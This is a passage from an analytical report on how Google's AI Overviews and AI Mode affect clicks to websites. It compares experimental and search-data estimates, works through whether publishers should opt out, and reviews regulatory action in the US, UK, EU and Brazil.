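The figure applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches in the study, including the 59% without one, the loss works out to about 16% of clicks. If AI Overviews appeared on 80% of searches and each had the same effect, the loss would be about 32%. That is probably too high for autumn 2026, because much of the September expansion was on searches for brand names, and people who search for a brand often want to visit its site regardless of what the AI Overview contains.

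### What happens in AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen's third group got AI Mode for every search and made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. Many people in the group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which may overstate clicks per search.

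Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa tested AI Mode more directly in a second experiment, published in August 2026. It had 1,100 participants and a preregistered plan. The researchers removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for some people and gave others only AI Mode. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research*. Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie: AI Mode senkt die Klickrate um 18,8 Prozentpunkte* that the AI Mode condition lasted a week.

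The share of searches that led to a click on an outside website fell by 18.8 percentage points with only AI Mode and rose by 8.8 points without AI features. Agarwal and Sen's April draft reports a similar rise, of 10 points, when they hid AI Overviews. Two teams with separate participants therefore found roughly the same loss of clicks from the AI features that Google shows by default.

In Agarwal and Sen's data, about 40% of ordinary Google searches led to a click. If the baseline was similar in the second experiment, the 18.8-point drop means AI Mode cut the share of searches that sent someone to a website by nearly half. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all got fewer clicks.

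Participants in the AI Mode group had no choice about using it. They reported less trust and satisfaction, and the share who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. People who choose to open AI Mode may do so for questions where they wouldn't have clicked much anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default than of how many visits AI Mode takes away now.

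### Estimates from search data

Most published estimates don't come from experiments. The best known is Ahrefs' finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks on the top result by 58% (Law, 2026, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*). Ahrefs took 150,000 keywords that had an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational keywords that didn't, and compared their average desktop click-through rates with those from December 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

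| CTR of the top result | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords without an AI Overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Keywords with one by December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

The rate fell by almost half even for keywords without an AI Overview. Ahrefs assumed that the other keywords would have declined in the same proportion:

expected CTR = 7.26% × (3.89 / 7.57) = 3.73%

The actual rate was 1.57%, 58% lower than expected without AI Overviews. Law then wrongly writes that for every 100 clicks a top page could once earn, Google now keeps 58. For every 100 clicks it got in 2023, the page would now get about 51 without AI Overviews and gets about 22 with them. So AI Overviews account for roughly 30 of the 78 lost clicks, and the rest disappeared for other reasons.

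The calculation depends on the two sets of keywords being alike except for the AI Overview. They probably aren't, because Google adds AI Overviews where it thinks a summary will help, and those may be the searches where people were losing interest in clicking anyway. Search Console's position figures could also exaggerate the fall, because a link in an AI Overview can give a page position 1. If Ahrefs took positions from Search Console, some of its "top results" in 2025 were small links in an AI answer.

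Seer Interactive's monthly series for 53 brands shows a long fall in 2025 and then a partial recovery. The last row applies Ahrefs' method to Seer's figures, with January 2025 as the starting point.

| Ordinary CTR | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI Overview | 3.19% | 1.31% | 2.36% |
| Searches without one | 2.75% | 3.16% | 3.82% |
| Estimated loss | – | 64% | 47% |

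The recovery is an 80% increase when calculated from unrounded numbers; Seer reports 85% because it used rounded ones. Searches without an AI Overview also rose by 21% over the same two months, so something other than AI Overviews must explain part of the change. Seer advises against forecasting growth from two months of data.

This series also uses Seer's fixed labels, which come from the latest check of each search, so some of the fall during 2025 may simply reflect when Google added AI Overviews to those searches. The fixed labels also don't fit well with Seer's suggestion that clicks rose on the other searches because AI Overviews had taken over the ones where people rarely click, since no search can move from one group to the other.

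Seer found that brands cited in an AI Overview got 120% more ordinary clicks per impression than brands that weren't cited, but this figure depends heavily on one client. That client had 47% of the uncited group's impressions and a CTR of only 0.20%. Without it, the uncited group's average CTR rises from 0.94% to 1.61%. If the cited group's average stays at 2.07%, its advantage shrinks to about 29%.

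The Pew study is older and measures something different. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. People ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview and 16% of pages without one. The difference in clicks remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, but they say their data can't establish cause.

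Pew's rates are far below those of Agarwal and Sen, who found that 27% of searches with an AI Overview led to a click. Pew counted every visit to a results page and looked only at the next page the person opened. Pew saved the results pages only in April, so it counted a click as browsing elsewhere if the link had dropped off the page by then. This probably made both of Pew's rates too low, but it may have had little effect on the ratio between them.

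### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once each percentage has its denominator beside it.

| Source | What the figure describes | Period | Loss of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | All websites, searches with an AI Overview | January–February 2026 | 39.8% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Top ordinary result, AI Overview above it | January–February 2026 | 48% |
| Agarwal and Sen | All websites, all searches (calculated) | January–February 2026 | 16% |
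| Ahrefs | Top result on informational keywords | December 2025 | 58% |
| Seer Interactive | 53 brands, searches with an AI Overview (calculated) | February 2026 | 47% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to results pages | March 2025 | 47% |

Ahrefs' 58% is best compared with the experiment's 48%, because both describe the top result. The 39.8% is lower partly because it covers every result and includes clicks on AI links. The ten-point gap between 58% and 48% could come from the choice of keywords, the way Search Console records positions, or the recovery that Seer saw after December.

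An estimate of the loss for a whole site is usually lower, because many of its visitors come from searches without an AI Overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages and estimated a loss of about 5% of search traffic. Xu and colleagues cite a higher estimate for Wikipedia, about 15%. Even a 15% loss overall is consistent with a 40% loss on the affected searches, if those searches used to bring in a little over a third of Wikipedia's search visitors.

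Comparisons over time can also pick up changes outside Google. Shi, Zhu and Gu found that wider access to ChatGPT Search reduced searches on traditional search engines by 9.4% on average, as PPC Land reported in July 2026. A publisher whose Google traffic fell as that access widened could easily have blamed AI Overviews for visits it lost to ChatGPT.

### Google's account

Google disputes that AI answers have taken much traffic from websites. In August 2025 it said that total clicks from ordinary results were "relatively stable year over year", and that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than before. It defines quality clicks as visits where the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI Clicks Are Better, What Does Your Data Say?* noted that Google published no data with either claim.

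Total clicks could stay stable even if AI Overviews displace many of them. If clicks per search fell by 16%, a 19% rise in searches would leave the total unchanged. Websites would still get fewer visits than the same searches would have brought without AI answers. Google did say that people were searching more, but searches can grow for many reasons, and Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign that AI Overviews are one of them.

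Google also said that traffic was moving between sites, with people clicking more on forums, videos and podcasts. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of publishers in which the median fall in visits from Google was 10% in mid-2025. Such a shift could explain that fall even if total visits from Google stayed about the same.

Google's claim about click quality is harder to defend. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in two measures close to Google's definition of quality, use of the back button and visits of under ten seconds. Their experiment is small compared with Google's data, and visits could have improved since 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI Overviews. But Google's executives have presented better clicks as an effect of AI Overviews, and the only public randomised test of that claim found no such effect.

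Google objected that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. The objection has some merit, because searches with an AI Overview differ from those without one, and Pew's adjustments may not have fully removed the difference. It also applies to Ahrefs and Seer, but it is much weaker against Agarwal and Sen, who compared searches of the same kind and randomized who saw the AI Overview.

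Google could settle most of this by publishing a test of its own, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Agarwal and Sen said in the Mobile Dev Memo podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google must have run such a test internally, on far more people than they could recruit.

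## Deciding whether a website should opt out

Opting out doesn't bring back the visits that AI answers displace, because the answers still appear on the search page. The owner risks losing the smaller number of visits that come through AI links to the site. Search Console has shown that number since December 2026, so owners can check it before deciding.

### Counting the clicks and estimating how many would return

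Wilson-Beales suggests adding up the AI clicks from Search and Discover, since one setting controls both, and giving the totals for each section of the site to whoever decides. These totals are the clicks the site could lose by opting out. The actual loss will be smaller if some people click the site's ordinary result instead.

The table assumes a site gets 100,000 AI impressions a month. It uses the combined click-through rate for Schwartz's ten sites (0.15%), Shepard's estimate (0.9%) and a rate near the top of Schwartz's list (4%).

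| AI CTR | Clicks exposed | Monthly loss if none return | Monthly loss if half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.9% | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| 4% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

It is probably optimistic for most sites to assume that half of the lost clicks would return through ordinary results. People can only switch to an ordinary result if there is one, and AI Mode usually shows none. Even for AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that about 30% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of ordinary results. If clicks follow the same pattern, about seven in ten of the people who could switch would have to do so for half of the clicks to return, even though the AI answer would still offer them links to other sites.

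Searches for the site's own name are an exception. Someone who types a company's name and clicks its link in the AI Overview will probably find the ordinary result just as easily. A site that gets many of its AI clicks this way could recover most of them.

If Shepard's 2.3% halo effect is real, a site that opts out could lose more than its exposed clicks. A site with 10,000 ordinary clicks a month would then also lose about 225 of those.

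### What a visit is worth

How much the lost visits matter depends on what each visit earns the site. Suppose the site in the example has an AI CTR of 0.9% and half of the clicks return, so opting out loses it 450 visits a month. If it earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits, it loses $9 a month. If it belongs to a repair company that turns 2% of visitors into customers and makes a $200 profit on each, it loses $1,800 a month.

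These values are invented, but they differ by a factor of 200, while the highest click-through rate in the table is only 27 times the lowest. An owner who knows the AI click-through rate to two decimal places but has only a vague idea of what a visit is worth should work on improving the estimate of a visit's value.

Visitors from AI features may also be worth more or less than others. The CMA expects Google to supply referral information that shows whether a visit came from an AI feature or from elsewhere in Search. Owners can then use their own analytics to see whether AI visitors subscribe, buy or leave at once. The CMA preferred this to a quality score from Google, partly because publishers would trust their own measurements more. Without this information, an owner can compare sales or sign-ups from pages that get most of their Google clicks from AI features with those from similar pages.

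### The Top Stories problem

News sites that appear in the Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews may have more to lose by opting out than the AI report suggests. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, found such boxes in 15.5% of US results and 17.46% of UK results for trending news, counting only results that had a Top Stories box at all. It didn't publish the sample sizes or dates.

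NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks opting out will probably remove a publisher from the Top Stories boxes inside AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Google hasn't confirmed this. NewzDash also found that these boxes didn't appear together with the usual, separate Top Stories box. If Shehata is right, a publisher that opted out wouldn't appear in Top Stories at all on pages where the box is inside the AI Overview.

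The UK rule may not help. The ban on penalising sites that opt out, set out in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, applies to search results "outside of search generative AI features". Google could argue that a headline box inside an AI Overview is part of an AI feature and so falls outside the ban.

As a rough estimate, a US publisher with 10,000 Top Stories clicks a month could treat 1,550 of them as at risk. That assumes its stories appear in the embedded boxes as often as NewzDash's average and get clicked equally often there. Some of these clicks may already be in the AI report, so adding the two numbers could count them twice. NewzDash said it planned to test the opt-out's effect directly, which would provide much better evidence than Shehata's reading of the setting.

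### Reasons that clicks don't settle

Some owners have good reasons to leave even if it costs them visits.

A subscription site sells information, so if it lets Google read a paywalled article, an AI answer could give away the part people would have paid for. Opting out makes the most sense when other sites don't have the same information. If 0.9% of AI appearances bring a click, and half of those clicks return after the site opts out, the site would break even if it gained one visit for every 220 appearances that had brought no click. That could happen with an exclusive investigation, but it is unlikely with a definition that many other sites also provide.

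Inaccurate summaries are another reason to opt out, especially for medical or financial sites whose names appear beside the mistakes. Publishers asked for a formal way to get wrongly attributed content corrected. The CMA decided this would be too burdensome, since Google indexes billions of websites, and noted that publishers could withdraw the affected content instead. Withdrawing it removes the site's link from the answer, but the mistake may stay if Google got it from somewhere else.

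Other owners object to Google using their work to write answers at all. Some told the CMA that they had agreed to let Google crawl their pages so it could show and link to them in search results, and that AI answers go beyond this. For these owners, the number of clicks may not matter much. But the opt-out is limited. Even if they also use Google-Extended to limit training, the CMA doesn't require Google to remove content that is already in its models. Google can also still get excluded content from open-source datasets.

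The bargaining argument is less convincing for a single site. The CMA says the controls will strengthen publishers' position when they negotiate content deals with Google. But a threat to leave works only if losing the content would hurt Google, and few sites are that hard to replace. Agarwal and Sen expect that large publishers may get licensing deals while smaller ones lack the power to negotiate them. Even a good deal might not replace what a visit provides, such as a chance to win a subscriber or learn what readers want.

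An AI link can make a site better known even when nobody clicks it. According to Abu-Fadel, Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said in October that it still matters to be where users are. Rahul Jain, who runs a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, argues that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps. Neither gives a figure for what this visibility is worth. A site owner could look for a rise in searches for the site's name, but would struggle to tell how much of it came from AI links.

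Google has also been making the links in its AI answers more prominent and adding carousels of recent articles, so a site that opts out now could miss an improvement in click-through rates. This isn't a strong reason to stay, because Shepard found that opting out is easy to reverse.

### Trying it on one section

An undecided owner can start by opting out a single directory, ideally one with enough AI clicks to measure and a low value per visit. A news publisher should probably not start with breaking news because of the uncertainty about Top Stories.

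The test can now answer a narrower question than Shepard's did, because Google provides the number of AI clicks:

share of AI clicks that return = 1 − (fall in total clicks / AI clicks exposed)

If a section got 900 AI clicks a month before opting out and its total clicks fell by 600 a month afterward, a third of the AI clicks came back as ordinary clicks, provided nothing else changed. A drop of more than 900 would mean that ordinary clicks fell too, as in Shepard's test.

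Small sections of a website need longer tests. Suppose a section gets 2,000 clicks a month, including 225 from AI features. After opting out, its total should fall by 225 if none of those clicks return and by about 113 if half do. Random variation in two monthly totals is large enough to hide that difference, so the owner would need about four months opted in and four months opted out to tell the two cases apart with confidence.

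The test can't separate AI Overviews from AI Mode. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, complained that publishers must opt out of all the features or none. The CMA considered requiring separate controls but decided that they would add complexity and that publishers could make meaningful choices without them. Google had told the CMA that the two features increasingly work as a single experience.

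Controls for individual pages, due by March 2027, will probably help more. The CMA expects them to suit publishers that can withdraw some of their content but not all of it. A newspaper could then keep its recipes in AI answers and withdraw its investigations without putting them in separate directories.

### Why leaving alone achieves little

Agarwal and Sen conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get traffic from a results page with an AI Overview whether or not it opts out, because the overview would still appear and cite other sites.

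The result could differ if many sites opted out together. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, one site got 24 visits with an AI link, 16 from ordinary results alone, and 32 when Google showed no AI Overview. Suppose the AI Overview disappears only if every site that could supply the answer opts out, and that if only one site stays, it gets all 30 AI clicks.

| Visits to one site | The others stay | The others leave |
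|---|---|---|
| It stays | 24 | 46 |
| It leaves | 16 | 32 |

If every site opted out, each would get 32 visits instead of 24. But whatever the others do, each site gets more visits by staying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so publishers could all dislike AI Overviews and still all remain in them.

Publishers probably face a harder situation than the table suggests. Many sites don't want to opt out, such as forums that benefit from AI answers and the sites of companies that want customers. Google could also rely on what its models have already learned. If competing publishers agreed to opt out together, that might raise competition-law problems.

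If many websites opted out, AI answers could get worse without disappearing, as Agarwal and Sen and other researchers have noted. This seems most likely for subjects with few original sources, such as local court cases, though even there Google could perhaps write a summary from a single site that rewrites everyone else's reports. Nobody seems to have tested how much worse the answers would have to get before people clicked more ordinary results.

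### How many sites have left

No one, including Google, seems to have published a count of opt-outs. The available evidence is a handful of remarks from publishers, all made before they could see their AI clicks. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off", and Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team hadn't tested the controls, according to Abu-Fadel.

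Dicker expected the click data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when publishers are reluctant to risk their traffic. It arrived four days after Black Friday, during the Christmas shopping season, so the first serious tests may not start until January.

David Buttle, founder of the publisher coalition SPUR, believes Google wants to send just enough traffic to keep publishers in its AI features voluntarily, so that it doesn't have to offer them anything else. A low number of opt-outs would fit that theory, but it would also fit the prisoner's dilemma above, or the simpler explanation that most publishers find the links useful. The number alone wouldn't show whether publishers are content.

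### Courts and regulators

#### United States

In September 2025, US District Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google let publishers opt their content out of its AI products. He had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, but no publisher had testified about the opt-out, and he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and argues that the evidence now exists, mainly in the randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40%. Radsch accepts that the experiment came too late for Mehta's case but says that authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India can still use it.

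The experiment provides much of the missing evidence on traffic. It doesn't settle the legal question, and Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that it doesn't establish an antitrust violation. Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out individually, the remedy that Mehta refused, would do little to repair the damage. Agarwal and Sen suggest more prominent source links and licensing payments as alternatives.

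According to Radsch, Google's answer is that AI sends publishers fewer but better clicks. But Google said in 2025 that total clicks were roughly stable, a claim the experiment couldn't test.

#### United Kingdom

The UK has gone furthest, with a binding rule that protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only when Google shows their content to users in the UK. A site in Ohio therefore has a legal right to stay out of AI answers shown in London, but it can stay out of those shown in Ohio only as long as Google offers the setting.

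Some respondents to the CMA's consultation warned that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out, and asked the CMA to move faster on fair payment terms. The CMA still expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position. It has promised to monitor whether publishers get fair payment and, if needed, to bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value". Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year.

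Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies, a former Google engineer now at University College London, argue that this kind of remedy won't work because it neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. In their response to the CMA, they cited an EU copyright law that gave publishers the right to refuse or demand a fee, which they said Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined.

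#### European Union

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and doesn't seem to have reached a decision. In July 2026 it asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence that choice, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Answers were due by 28 August, three days before Google made the setting available worldwide and three months before it released click data. Many publishers must have answered without having tried the opt-out or knowing what they would lose by using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, points out that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic.

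Five French publishing and digital marketing groups added a complaint in late October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France. They say publishers have no "effective control" over how Google uses their content. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, and they haven't published the complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

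A separate EU decision on Google Search, which includes a €460 million fine, doesn't cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

#### Brazil

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, began looking into Google's use of news headlines and short excerpts in 2019. Its investigators recommended closing the case for lack of evidence, but on 23 April 2026 its tribunal voted unanimously to continue because AI answers had changed how Google uses publishers' work. The theory is that Google may be exploiting news outlets that depend on it for readers, by taking value from their content without proportionate payment.

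CADE formally opened the proceeding by early May and gave Google 30 days to file a defence, according to MLex's *Google News administrative proceeding begins in Brazil* (2026). The Rio Times (2026) reported that Google called the decision a "misunderstanding" of how its products work. There seems to be no ruling yet.

Martins (2026) reported in *Brazil’s Competition Watchdog Opens Google Probe Over Publisher Pay* that the investigation will also examine whether outlets that opt out become less visible. CADE commissioner Camila Pires Alves warned that total traffic figures can't answer such questions on their own. She recommended collecting impressions, clicks and zero-click searches separately for each feature, type of search and kind of publisher. Google's new report gives site owners only part of this data.
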